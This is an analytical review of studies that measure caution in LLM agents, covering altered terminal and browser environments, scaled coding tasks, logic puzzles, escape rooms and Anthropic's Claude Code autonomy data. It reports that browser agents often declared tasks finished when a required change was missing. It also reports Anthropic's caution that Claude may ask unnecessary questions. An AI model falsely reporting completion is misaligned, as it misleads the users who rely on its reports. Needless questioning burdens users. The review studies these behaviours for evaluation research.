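GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did much worse on the altered tasks. In one drawing task, for example, it had to write code that drew an object upside down. As the check, it also had to include a line at the top of the canvas. It flipped the line correctly but sometimes left the object upright. These results measure success in models from 2023, but newer agents could also understand a rule and fail to apply it.

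Wu and colleagues tried to make the altered tasks as hard as the originals but acknowledge that this isn't always possible. Base 11 has an extra digit to learn, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are more common in text, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ordinary counting. Base 16 has more extra digits than base 11, so familiarity explains these results better than the number of digits does.

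For the read-only folder, the comprehension check could be "Can you save a file in /workspace right now?" The researcher should ask this in a separate session with the same note, because the question might prompt the agent to check the folder. If the agent answers wrongly, the researcher can't treat its behaviour in the disclosed variant as a response to a known change. Logs can't replace this check because, as Kadu and colleagues point out, they can show that a model received information but not that it understood it.

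### Why extra turns are not yet caution

All seven models took more turns in the altered environments. On Endless Terminals, the three that adapted best (GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on average. The three that adapted worst (GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4.20 and Mistral-Large-3) took less than one extra turn.

The better models may have taken more extra turns because they were more persistent, not because they were more careful. With the read-only folder, an agent may try to save a file and get an error, then look up the permissions, change them and save again. That agent takes three extra turns without testing whether a step was right. An agent that gives up after the error takes no extra turns.

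Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each turn by its purpose. Inspecting means examining files or requirements before attempting a solution, and diagnosing means looking for the cause of a failure. Retrying means repeating a failed method with no important change. Verifying, the label closest to caution, means checking the output against the task's requirements.

The study labelled only runs in the altered environments, so there are no figures from the original environments for comparison. For the seven models, it reports how often runs included a retry and what agents did after a diagnosis or a failed step, but not what share of turns were spent inspecting, diagnosing or verifying. These results can't show whether the models verified more in the altered environments than in the original ones.

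| | Runs with at least one retry | Runs that ended right after a failed or partial step | Diagnoses followed at once by a successful new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 9.8% | 14% | 71% |
| **Kimi-2.6** | 18.1% | 11% | 41% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 17.4% | 12% | 47% |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 15.2% | 20% | 57% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 27.8% | 21% | 30% |
| **Grok-4.20** | 40.7% | 16% | 31% |
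| **Mistral-Large-3** | 28.1% | 31% | 27% |

The three weakest adapters retried more often and were more likely to stop after a step that hadn't fully worked. Retries add turns without adding verification, while early stops reduce the number of turns, so the total could stay much the same even if an agent's caution changed.

Failing to notice the change doesn't explain all of the weaker results. GPT-5.5 recognized that something was wrong in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%, but GPT-5.5 found a way around the problem in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%.

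Knowing when an agent first sees evidence of a change is useful for studying caution, because earlier checks can't be a response to the change. In one task, agents had to build a login service. The altered environment contained a setting that let the program build normally but stopped it from starting. In one run, GPT-5.5 launched the program to test it, found the error and fixed it. In another, it stopped after confirming that the file existed. GPT-5.5 was more careful in the first run, but it saw no sign of a change until it launched the program, so novelty can't have caused that check.

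Checks before the first sign of the alteration should therefore be about equally common in the original and altered environments. The comparison should use checks after that sign. The original environment has no such sign, so counting there should start at the same stage of the task, such as the first launch.

Another training experiment shows why success rates can't be used to measure how often a model checks its work. Singh and colleagues gave a model a small reward for verifying its work after its last change. The share of altered-environment runs with such a check rose from 49.4% to 87.3%, but the success rate barely changed, from 37.9% to 38.0%.

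### Browser tasks with and without a fault

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of pairing for agents that operate websites. They built 519 task pairs on seven self-hosted websites. The altered versions contained faults such as slow responses, phishing emails and hidden buttons. Every fault had to be one that an agent could detect and work around. Grading used the website's stored data rather than the agent's report.

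The faults lowered success rates by an average of 22.9 percentage points across six agents that read web pages as text. In 75% of the failures that Yin and colleagues classified for these agents, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing.

One type of fault returned a success message but saved nothing, and the agents failed in 70% of the 504 runs that included it. Gemini-3.1-Pro, for instance, submitted a request to return a purchase, received a false confirmation and finished without checking the order's status.

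The agent failed to verify, but this doesn't show that the fault made it less cautious. It might also have skipped the check on the unmodified website, where the return would have gone through and nobody would have noticed the omission. Its success can fall sharply while its caution stays the same. To measure a change in caution, a researcher would have to count how often the agent checks the order on each version of the website.

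People's success changed much less. On a subset of 140 tasks, participants attempted each version twice in a row.

| | Success, first attempt | Success, second attempt | Median browser events, first attempt | Median browser events, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unmodified website** | 76.4% | 80.7% | 37 | 26.5 |
| **Website with a fault** | 66.4% | 75.0% | 47 | 32 |

On the second attempt, the fault raised the number of browser events by 21%, while success fell by only 5.7 points, so lower success is a weaker explanation for the extra activity than it would be for the agents. But some of the extra events may have been repairs or retries, which the study doesn't separate from checks.

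The repeated attempts also vary familiarity without changing the task. An agent could likewise attempt a task twice while remembering its first attempt. If it checked less the second time, familiarity would be one explanation, but it might also succeed more often because it remembered the solution.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) measured information gathering more directly, but its main experiment had no matched pairs. The agents explored a grid where they could see only nearby squares. They could use energy to see further with a scan or to reveal hidden squares with a measurement. Using up a limited resource to get information is closer to caution than taking an extra turn is.

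The stronger models mostly scanned and measured at the start, then almost stopped. The environment changed every 25 steps, so this suggests that the changes did little to make the models gather more information, although many successful games ended within about 50 steps. All the games also combined hidden rules, unreliable observations and changing conditions. Without an unaltered version of each game, we can't tell how much of the scanning was a response to novelty and how much to difficulty. Scans that use up resources would be more informative in matched environments like AGNI's.

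### Pairs with nearly equal success rates

AGNI makes tasks harder by design. Its instructions to GPT-5.5 require each change to measurably lower the success of a weaker or less careful agent. They also rule out mild changes, such as moving a file to where one obvious search would find it. Comparing the base and novel variants therefore always mixes novelty with difficulty.

A study of caution could use the mild changes that AGNI rejects, or even milder ones such as new tool names. It could also start with existing pairs. When Singh and colleagues assembled their test sets, they grouped pairs by how much the change lowered success, and one group has only small drops. GPT-5.5's results on Terminal-Bench 2 could also be useful, since its success fell only from 88.8% to 79.7%. Researchers would need more than five runs per task to be confident that the two success rates were close.

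For the deletion job, the altered environment might store the customer records in a different folder that the agent can find with one search. Suppose the agent succeeds 94% of the time in the original environment and 93% in the altered one, but its checks per deletion rise from 0.5 to 0.9, not counting the search for the folder. The one-point drop in success would do little to explain the increase in checks.

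The disclosed variant could then show whether surprise matters. If checks fall back to 0.5 per deletion when the instruction mentions the new folder, the agent was probably reacting to the unexpected change. If they stay at 0.9, the agent may be wary of the unfamiliar folder even when told about it, or the added note may itself be making the agent careful. Adding an irrelevant note to the base task would help distinguish these two explanations.

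## Tasks made harder while familiarity stays the same

The experiments with renamed tools and altered environments change novelty and aim to keep difficulty constant. The reverse design keeps the setting the same and makes the task harder. It shows how much more agents read, ask and check because of difficulty alone, an increase that researchers should not attribute to novelty. Three studies from 2026 use this design. They all report success and count tool calls, but none was designed to measure caution.

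### Larger coding tasks

Editing Python code is familiar work for an agent. In *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) generated 6,840 tasks, each requiring a standard change to a program, such as removing unused functions. They made the tasks larger along four axes, one at a time.

| Axis | What grows from 5 to 200 |
|---|---|
| **Function traversal** | Functions the agent has to edit |
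| **Function search** | Functions the agent has to leave alone |
| **Runtime resolution** | Steps in a calculation that determines which code runs |
| **Instruction following** | Extra instructions, such as adding a comment |

The type of code and the requested change stay the same along each axis, so familiarity should change little. However, programs with 200 of these functions may be rarer in training data than programs with five.

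Balepur and colleagues ran six agents, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A small language model labelled each tool call as reading, analyzing, searching, editing, testing or other. Analyzing includes working out which functions call each other, and testing includes syntax checks and test cases. The labels matched a researcher's for 94% of a sample of 160 calls.

The number of reading and analyzing calls grew with task size on every axis except runtime resolution. Testing, the label closest to verification, made up 8% of all calls and did not grow in this way.

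The extra reading is weak evidence of caution, because a larger program has more code to understand. The agents made 69% of their reading calls and 56% of their analyzing calls before their first edit, when they had no change to check. Some of the later calls may have been checks, since an agent that rereads a function after editing it is verifying its work even if the call is labeled "reading". The agents could not ask the user anything, so the study can't show whether larger tasks lead to more clarifying questions.

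The agents' baseline success rate also stayed about the same as tasks grew larger and structurally more difficult, whereas models without tools did worse. On three of the axes, the agents were nearly always right at every size, often because they wrote a short script that could handle 200 functions as easily as five. Their extra reading therefore can't be a response to frequent failure, and the lack of extra testing doesn't show what they would do if they often failed. *SciExplore* (2026) similarly reports that, in scientific search tasks, the number of lookups a question required did not correlate with its difficulty for agents.

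Balepur and colleagues found a task that became harder for agents as it grew. The agent is given two blocks of code that do almost the same calculation, with variables renamed and lines reordered to disguise the overlap. It has to move the shared lines into one place and keep only the difference separate. As the blocks grew from 5 to 200 lines, success fell and the number of analyzing calls rose sharply, while the number of edits stayed low. The agents preserved what the code did in over 90% of cases. When they failed, it was usually because they left too many lines separate. Running the code would not have revealed this mistake, so an agent could have tested its work thoroughly and still failed.

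Agents tested more as difficulty increased on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that people have rated by how long a developer would need. They also read, analyzed and edited more. Runs with more test calls were less likely to succeed, even after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the model. But the problems come from different projects, and an agent that makes more edits has more to test.

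*ClawLoop* (2026) describes two successful runs in which an agent produced reports from data files. The agent spent 6 of its 15 turns checking its output on the harder task, including recalculating totals and checking the sort order, and 1 of its 6 turns on the easier one. These turns were clearly verification, but two runs are too few to establish an effect of difficulty.

How much an agent checks also depends on the model. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), Claude Opus 5 ran tests an average of 9.2 times on one coding task, compared with 3.6 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. A study of difficulty therefore has to compare the same model on easier and harder tasks.

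### Required information and extra checks

Suppose an agent needs ten queries to find all of a customer's records on a hard deletion job and four on an easy one. It makes twelve queries on the hard job and six on the easy one, then performs one deletion in each. It made twice as many queries on the hard job, but both times it made two more than it needed, so if the extra queries were checks, its caution did not change.

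Dividing the extra queries by the necessary ones would give 0.2 for the hard job and 0.5 for the easy one, which would make the agent look less careful on the hard job. Counting extra queries per deletion avoids this problem.

Extra calls are not all checks, however. *CARE-PO* (2026), a study of wasted tool calls, distinguishes four kinds:

- Exploring information unrelated to the goal
- Confirming a fact again when the agent already has enough information to finish
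- Using several calls where one would do
- Repeating the same call

Only the second is verification, and *CARE-PO* calls it "over-verification". That name is too harsh for some cases, since checking a record again may be worthwhile before a permanent deletion.

To count extra calls, a researcher has to know how many the task requires. This is hard to establish for ordinary coding tasks, but some puzzles are built so that the minimum is known.

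### Logic puzzles with missing clues

In *ZebraArena*, Zhao, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, what pet each person has, and so on. They withheld one to six clues from each puzzle, but the agent could make up for them by asking true-or-false questions, such as whether the second house is red.

The puzzles require little knowledge of the world, and a program can generate unlimited new ones. But they are only partly unfamiliar, because zebra puzzles are a well-known type and the ones in the experiment were adapted from an earlier benchmark. The main novelty was therefore the need to ask for missing information.

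A puzzle becomes harder when it has more houses and attributes or more missing clues. Zhao and colleagues treat the number of missing clues as the minimum number of queries. They also count the useful queries, whose answers ruled out at least one remaining solution. The table shows averages for the largest puzzles, with the number of other queries calculated by subtracting the useful queries from the total.

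| | Missing clues | Success | Queries | Useful queries | Other queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 1 | 93.4% | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| **GPT-5** | 6 | 100% | 26.6 | 13.1 | 13.5 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 1 | 90.8% | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 6 | 99.2% | 16.3 | 13.1 | 3.2 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 1 | 81.6% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 6 | 21.5% | 10.3 | 7.3 | 3.0 |

(The abstract gives a success rate of only 60% for GPT-5 on hard puzzles, which conflicts with these detailed results.)

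With six missing clues, GPT-5 made 20.6 more queries than the stated minimum, but this figure overstates how many were unnecessary. A missing clue may rule out many solutions, while a true-or-false answer often rules out fewer. If three or more solutions remain, even a perfect solver can't count on one query to identify the right one. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini each averaged 2.2 useful queries to replace a single clue, which suggests that the number of queries needed is well above the stated minimum.

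The queries that ruled nothing out are more likely to reflect caution. Their answers already followed from what the agent had been told, so it may have been checking its reasoning, or it may not have noticed that it could work out the answer. GPT-5 made about one such query for every two useful ones when one clue was missing, and about one for every useful one when six were missing. A lower success rate can't explain this increase, because GPT-5 succeeded no less often with six clues missing.

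Another experiment suggests that GPT-5 could do without most of these queries. On medium-sized puzzles with four missing clues, it averaged 14.9 queries with no query budget. When Zhao and colleagues told it that its budget was 15, it used only 8.5 and still solved every puzzle. The number of useful queries stayed at 7.4, so the others fell from 7.5 to 1.1. GPT-5 may have been making the extra checks because it saw no reason to limit them, or it may have been asking carelessly. Either way, a study of caution should give agents the same apparent reason to limit their checks at every level of difficulty.

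Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, did not make more queries per missing clue on harder puzzles. Its success rate fell from 81.6% to 21.5%, but it made about 1.7 queries per missing clue when six were missing, compared with 1.8 when one was. In 37% of the puzzles with six missing clues, it made fewer than six valid queries.

### Escape rooms with unfamiliar tools

*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li et al., 2026) tests agents in a less familiar setting. Its 270 tasks are text-based escape rooms in which the agent uses unfamiliar tools to find a final answer. For example, one tool might extract a file containing a map, another might calculate the shortest route on it, and a third might take that result as a number. The rooms have 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 linked tools and items, and many later steps depend on results from much earlier ones.

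The agent can inspect a tool or item to learn what it does, or try to use it. Guo and colleagues calculated the fewest calls needed for each room and reported averages for the first four levels.

| Linked tools and items | Fewest calls needed | Claude Opus 4.6: calls | Claude Opus 4.6: success | GPT-5.4: calls | GPT-5.4: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 9.0 | 13.1 | 90.0% | 13.2 | 96.7% |
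| **10** | 18.2 | 36.0 | 83.3% | 52.2 | 83.3% |
| **15** | 27.7 | 58.7 | 80.0% | 120.0 | 70.0% |
| **20** | 36.6 | 101.2 | 71.0% | 213.6 | 53.3% |

At 25, the success rate fell to 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43.3% for GPT-5.4. People's success rate fell less, from 98.3% in the smallest rooms to 80.0% in the largest.

The minimum number of calls needed rises about fourfold between the first and last rows. The number of calls above that minimum rises much faster, from 4 to 65 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4 to 177 for GPT-5.4, so the higher minimum explains only part of the increase in calls.

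Much of the rest seems to come from mistakes. In the rooms with 20 tools and items, Claude Opus 4.6 made 17.1% of its attempts to use something that depended on earlier results before it had all of those results. Only 48.0% of such attempts used values that Guo and colleagues could trace to the right earlier results. The others used guesses or values from the wrong place. After a failed attempt, the room's feedback shows which values were wrong, so guessing again can be a reasonable way to make progress, though it isn't verification.

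Failed runs also affect the averages. An agent that gets stuck may keep trying until it reaches its action limit, which adds many calls. Another may give up early. Guo and colleagues suspect GPT-5 did this in the rooms with 20 tools and items, where it succeeded only 20.0% of the time and averaged 120.4 calls. Averaging only the successful runs would exclude these cases, but the runs left at the higher levels would come mostly from the easier rooms.

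Tool calls that an agent needs to complete a task can look like caution. In one room with ten tools and items, Claude Opus 4.6 inspected all ten before using them and made no errors. It needed those inspections to learn what each tool required, just as an agent would need to read the manual for the in-house deletion tool. To measure caution, a researcher would have to count other actions, such as inspecting a tool again or confirming a result before relying on it.

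Familiarity also changes somewhat between levels. A larger room usually contains more kinds of unfamiliar tools, but the agent also has more time to get used to how the room works. A researcher could reduce the first problem by using the same few kinds of tools in every room and varying only the number of steps.

### Why the three settings can't be compared directly

Agents didn't test more as the generated coding tasks got larger, but their calls beyond the minimum rose quickly with the size of the escape rooms. The coding study counted tests, whereas the escape-room study counted every call, including failed guesses. The agents also nearly always succeeded on most of the coding tasks but often failed in the larger rooms. Because of these differences, the two results don't establish that difficulty makes agents more cautious in unfamiliar settings.

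The logic puzzle study doesn't fill the gap because it used older models than the coding study, and its agents could only ask questions and give an answer, so they never had to decide whether to take a permanent action. Either difference could affect the number of calls as much as familiarity does. The three studies are more useful for showing how calls change with difficulty within each setting.

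## Extra checking on work that is hard but familiar

The agents in those three studies could not ask a user what to do, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often Claude Code asks for clarification on simple and complex tasks, so the result is about caution rather than success. People use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software engineering, which is familiar work for the model, although the study did not measure familiarity.

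### What the Claude Code study counted

Anthropic analyzed 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. On more complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often and users interrupted it more often, but Claude's questions increased faster than the interruptions.

Accounts of the study differ on what "twice as often" compares. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says Claude asks questions more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest ones. The study's summary, which The Greek Courier reprints in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), compares Claude's questions with users' interruptions on the most complex tasks.

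Anthropic compares Claude's questions with users' interruptions in the summary, and Claude's questions on complex tasks with those on simple tasks in the main text. Both findings would be true if, for example, Claude asked a question in 6% of turns on the simplest tasks and 14% on the most complex, and users interrupted 6% of turns on the most complex. Only the comparison between simple and complex tasks shows how Claude's caution changes with complexity.

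Claude also rated complexity. It sorted sessions from Anthropic's own staff into four levels. In a related analysis of other companies' agents, Anthropic gives editing a line of code as an example of a minimal-complexity task and writing a compiler as a high-complexity one. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read users' sessions, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where possible.

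A complexity rating measures neither structural difficulty nor baseline success rate. It may also depend on the behavior it is supposed to explain. If Claude read a whole session before rating it, a long exchange of questions could have made the task look more complex. Rating only the user's first request would avoid this.

To find out why Claude stopped, Anthropic had it classify the reasons in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The table lists the most common reasons, with an assessment in the last column of whether each is caution in the sense used here.

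| Why Claude stopped | Share | Is it caution? |
|---|---|---|
| **To offer a choice between approaches** | 35% | Yes, if a wrong choice would do harm |
| **To gather diagnostic information or test results** | 21% | Only if it is testing its own work |
| **To clarify a vague or incomplete request** | 13% | Yes, if it could have guessed instead |
| **To request missing credentials or access** | 12% | No, because it can't continue without them |
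| **To get approval before acting** | 11% | Yes |

A count of all stops would therefore overstate caution. The table also combines simple and complex tasks, so it doesn't show which reasons become more common as tasks get harder.

In a separate sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or correct Claude (32%). Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

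Anthropic takes the extra questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude can partly judge its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect the result. One such feature is Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing any files. If people use it mainly for complex tasks, it could raise the number of questions on those tasks even if Claude were no more uncertain about them.

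### Five explanations for the extra questions

Complex tasks differ from simple ones in several ways that could each lead to more questions.

| Explanation | Why complex tasks would lead to more questions | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher expected error** | Claude expects to make more mistakes | Success rates from repeated runs of each task |
| **Vaguer requests** | The user leaves more details open | The same task with every detail specified |
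| **More decision points** | There are more choices to ask about | Questions per decision instead of per session |
| **Higher stakes** | A mistake would do more damage | The same task on a live system and on a disposable copy |
| **Less familiar material** | Complex projects use rarer tools or private code | The same task with common and rare tools, matched on success rate |

The whole increase could come from sessions having more decision points, even if Claude treats each decision the same way. If Claude asks about one decision in 20, it will average 0.2 questions in a session with 4 decisions and 0.5 in a session with 10. The amount of reading grew with the size of coding tasks in much the same way.

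The evidence on expected error is incomplete. Anthropic found that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If expected error drives Claude's questions, Claude should also have asked fewer of them on those tasks. But the study reports only human interventions, and the tasks and the product may also have changed.

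Only 0.8% of the actions Claude took through Anthropic's public API appeared irreversible, which suggests that most agent work carries little risk of permanent damage. However, that sample covers many products besides Claude Code, and the irreversible actions may be concentrated in complex tasks.

The last explanation matters most here because it would mean Claude asked the extra questions partly in response to novelty. A complex job is more likely to involve an internal library that Claude has never seen, even when the programming language is familiar. The study therefore can't show how much more Claude would ask if tasks became harder but stayed just as familiar.

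Anthropic suspects that experienced users bring more of the complex tasks. They interrupt Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, and let it run without manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20%. Their requests may also leave more or less for Claude to ask about.

Comparing simple and complex sessions from the same person would remove many of these differences, but it would require several sessions per person. A later Anthropic study drew about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each.

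Even detailed session records might not separate the five explanations, because a large job is often vague, error-prone and risky at once. An experiment could take one complex task and change one thing at a time. If Claude asked five questions about the original request but only one after the user specified every detail, the request's vagueness would explain most of its questions. If it still asked five, a researcher could next reduce the risk by running the task on a disposable copy of the system.

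### When a check is worth its cost

An agent can have good reason to check more on harder work even when it knows the risks exactly. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the planned step is wrong
- q, the chance that the check catches the error
- L, the loss that catching the error avoids
- c, the cost of the check

Without a check, the agent's expected loss is p × L. With one, the agent pays c, and it still loses L if the step is wrong and the check misses the error. Its expected cost is then c + p × (1 − q) × L. This is lower than p × L when

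p × q × L > c

The rule assumes that a check never rejects a correct step and that fixing an error takes no further work once the agent finds it. If either assumption is false, the rule needs an extra term to account for it.

Suppose a mistaken deletion means a loss of 100, and a check means a loss of 5 but catches 80% of errors. The agent should check when p, the probability of an error, is above 5 ÷ (0.8 × 100) = 0.0625. The table applies this threshold to an easy and a hard SQL deletion job, both with known error rates.

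| | Easy SQL job | Hard SQL job |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of error (p)** | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| **Expected cost without a check** | 3 | 20 |
| **Expected cost with a check** | 5.6 | 9 |
| **Better choice** | Don't check | Check |

This agent knows SQL equally well for both jobs, but it checks only the hard one. It isn't averse to risk or ambiguity, since it only minimizes its expected loss. We should therefore expect an agent with no aversion to the unknown to do extra checking on hard, familiar work.

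The rule can also explain why an agent checks the same step more than once. If a step with a 20% chance of error passes one check, that chance falls to about 4.8%. A second, independent check would avoid an expected loss of only 3.8, which is too little to justify it. If the chance of error started at 50%, it would still be about 17% after one passed check. A second check would be worthwhile, but a third would not.

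The five explanations for Claude's questions affect the rule in different ways. Higher expected error raises p, and higher stakes raise L. A vague request also raises p, and it may make asking the user more useful than running a test, because only the user knows what they meant. With more decision points, the agent applies the rule more often. Unfamiliarity may raise p, make p harder to estimate, or both.

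Harder work doesn't always justify more checks, because its errors may be harder to catch. If a check on the hard SQL job caught only 20% of errors, it would cost 5 but reduce the expected loss by only 4. In an extreme case, Balepur and colleagues' agents left too many lines of code separate, a mistake that running the code could not have revealed.

An agent can apply the rule only to its own estimate of p. If an overconfident agent estimates the hard job's chance of error at 0.05 when it is really 0.20, it will skip a worthwhile check, and a researcher might mistake this for recklessness.

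### When the chance of error is unknown

Now suppose the agent is using the in-house tool for the first time and has no record of errors. It estimates that the chance of a mistake is between 0.01 and 0.10, with an average of 0.03. L, q and c are the same as before.

An agent that uses the average expects a check to save 0.03 × 0.8 × 100 = 2.4, which is less than the cost of 5, so it doesn't check. An agent that plans for the worst case uses 0.10 instead of 0.03. It expects a check to save 8, so it checks.

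| | Uses the average | Plans for the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy SQL job, p = 0.03** | Don't check | Don't check |
| **Hard SQL job, p = 0.20** | Check | Check |
| **In-house tool, p from 0.01 to 0.10, average 0.03** | Don't check | Check |

The two agents behave identically in SQL, so we could not distinguish them with any amount of data on hard but familiar jobs. They differ only on the job whose chance of error is uncertain. Planning for the worst case is a strong form of ambiguity aversion, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues' most cautious policy for naming digits worked similarly.

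The two agents behave differently only if the penalty for a check is between 2.4 and 8. At a penalty of 2, both would check the in-house job, and at 9, neither would. A researcher could vary the penalty, for example by deducting points for each question, and record when the agent stops asking. An agent that stops at 2.4 is using the average, while one that continues up to 8 is planning for the worst case.

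Many agents may fall somewhere in between. An agent that weighted the worst case and the average equally would act as if p were 0.065, just above the threshold. It would check the in-house job if checking cost 5, but not if it cost slightly more.

Risk aversion can make an agent check the easy SQL job too, since it might prefer a certain loss of 5 to a 3% chance of losing 100. How much it checks its SQL work shows how large this effect is. If it checks more with the in-house tool, at the same average chance of error, that increase is better evidence of ambiguity aversion.

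All of this depends on the agent's average estimate being 0.03 for both jobs. As with the matched bets, a researcher can't take that for granted. If the agent's average estimate for the in-house tool were 0.08, it would check even if it weren't planning for the worst.

### Checks that teach the agent something

A check in a new environment can help with later steps as well as the current one. If an agent lists the matching records before its first deletion with the in-house tool, it may learn that the tool's date filter includes archived accounts, which would help with every later deletion. The agent would learn less from the same check in SQL, because it already knows how the date filter works there.

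This gives an agent another reason to check more in an unfamiliar environment, even if it isn't averse to ambiguity. Suppose the in-house tool has a two-in-nine chance of being error-prone, with p = 0.10, and otherwise p = 0.01. The average p is still 0.03, so checking a single deletion saves 2.4 and costs 5, for a net loss of 2.6.

But suppose the first check also reveals which kind of tool it is. The agent can then check later deletions only if the tool is error-prone, in which case each check saves 8 and costs 5, for a gain of 3. Before the first check, the expected gain for each later deletion is two-ninths of 3, or about 0.67. For four later deletions, the total is about 2.7, slightly more than the loss of 2.6. An agent that uses the average should therefore check the first of five deletions but not a deletion it will make only once.

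A drop in checking over the session doesn't show that the early checks were for learning, because an agent averse to ambiguity would also check less as it got to know the tool.

A better test puts the unfamiliar element at the last step, when the agent has no later steps to prepare for by learning. In one version of the job, the agent would use SQL until the final deletion, when it would have to use the in-house tool. In the second, it would use the in-house tool throughout, and in the third, SQL throughout. The table shows invented results for checks per deletion.

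| | First deletion | Last deletion |
|---|---|---|
| **SQL throughout** | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **In-house tool, used for the first time** | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The in-house tool adds 0.9 checks at the first deletion but 0.4 at the last. The difference of 0.5 estimates how much checking the agent does for the sake of later steps. The remaining 0.4 could include a response to difficulty, so the researcher would have to match the two final deletions on success rate. The researcher also needs the SQL version because agents may check more at the end of any job, when no later step would expose an earlier mistake.

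For this to work, the agent has to know that the deletion is the last one and that it won't use the tool again. The instruction could state how many deletions there are, and the researcher could turn off any memory that carries over between sessions. The in-house tool should also appear only at the last step. If the tool were on the agent's list from the start, the agent could investigate it before the researcher began counting.

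Even in a last-step experiment, where learning has no actual value, an agent may check its work out of a habit it formed in training, when learning was valuable.

### A robot controller with separate signals

Few systems respond separately to how unfamiliar a situation is and how well they are doing in it. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, describe one for training robots. It controls exploration noise (the random variation that makes a robot try slightly different movements) rather than caution.

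The controller measures novelty with two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to copy the first one's output in situations the robot meets. The second network tends to copy less accurately in situations unlike those it trained on, so the controller treats an unusually large error as a sign of novelty.

The controller measures competence with predictions of future reward. It treats competence as low when the predicted reward is well below average or when five separate predictions are unusually far apart. It uses both signals to set the noise level, starting from a base of 0.30.

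| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | 1.4 × base = 0.42 | 1.0 × base = 0.30 |
| **Familiar** | 1.2 × base = 0.36 | 0.4 × base = 0.12 |

Yardımcı and Çoğurcu had two conflicting rationales for how much the robot should explore when it is doing badly in a familiar situation. Their design notes called for little exploration, because more would not help and might make the robot lose skills. A review of the literature behind their design specification instead recommended moderate exploration, because the robot was struggling in a situation it knew. The controller they tested follows the second rationale and raises the noise slightly above the base level.

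They trained a robot model on seven simulated tasks and measured its success rate on each. They counted a task as lost if its success rate over the last five evaluations fell below half its starting level. The model lost no tasks in three training runs with the controller. It lost at least one task in two of the three runs with constant noise, and in all three runs with noise levels that a network learned. With so few runs, the difference between the controller and constant noise could easily be due to chance.

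The experiment doesn't show which rationale is right, because Yardımcı and Çoğurcu tested the controller as a whole. To find out, they would have to change only the familiar, low-competence setting and train the robot again. The four settings also can't serve as levels of caution, because more noise could make a robot less careful when it grips an object, and an agent that checks a deletion is not acting more randomly.

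Recording both signals could still be useful in a study of agents. Before each deletion, a researcher could record how familiar the tool is and how often the agent succeeds at that kind of job, then see which better predicts whether the agent checks first. The robot's two signals may overlap, because its competence signal relies partly on disagreement between predictions, which may be larger in unfamiliar situations. The agent's success rate should therefore come from separate runs.

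## What the designs share, and a study that combines them

Each of the seven cases changes one part of a task and keeps another the same, but in every case something else changes too.

| | What changes | What stays the same | What slips | Measure of caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retold puzzles** | The story | Positions, moves and solutions | Memory load, and knowledge that the story brings in | None (solving time and success) |
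| **Matched bets** | Knowledge of the subject | The stated chance of winning | The real chance of winning | Indirect: choices and prices, but no checks |
| **Renamed planning problems** | Names of actions and facts | Rules and shortest plans | Success, and hints in the names | Refusals, with little reason to refuse |
| **Renamed tools and code** | Names of tools or variables | What the tools or code do | Information, tool choice and grading | None (one study counted tool calls) |
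| **Altered terminal tasks** | One feature of the environment | Instruction and grading | Difficulty, including the work of finding the change | Checks, but only in altered environments |
| **Larger tasks** | Size, or the number of missing clues | The kind of task | Necessary reading, and repeated mistakes | Tests and queries, mixed with other calls |
| **Claude Code sessions** | Complexity, as Claude rated it | Mostly the field of work | Vagueness, stakes, number of decisions and novelty | Requests for clarification |

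The Claude Code study measures caution most directly but controls the least. The retold puzzles and renamed planning problems control structure most tightly, but their results are almost entirely about success or solving time.

### The missing four-cell study

To separate the effects of novelty and difficulty on caution, a study must fill all four cells of the grid and count cautious actions in each. No published study seems to have done this. Two short searches of preprints posted since December 2025 found none, although an older study, or one that uses different terms, may exist.

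Singh and colleagues come closest to separating novelty from difficulty. They sorted their pairs of terminal tasks by the difficulty of the original task (easy, medium or hard) and by the share of its successes that the alteration removed. Each pair has an original and an altered version, so the easy and hard pairs together cover all four combinations of novelty and difficulty. But they labeled agents' checks only in the altered environments, so they have no data on checks in the familiar ones. A researcher could label the original runs as well. The labeling model would have to work without a description of the alteration, because the description would reveal which version the run came from.

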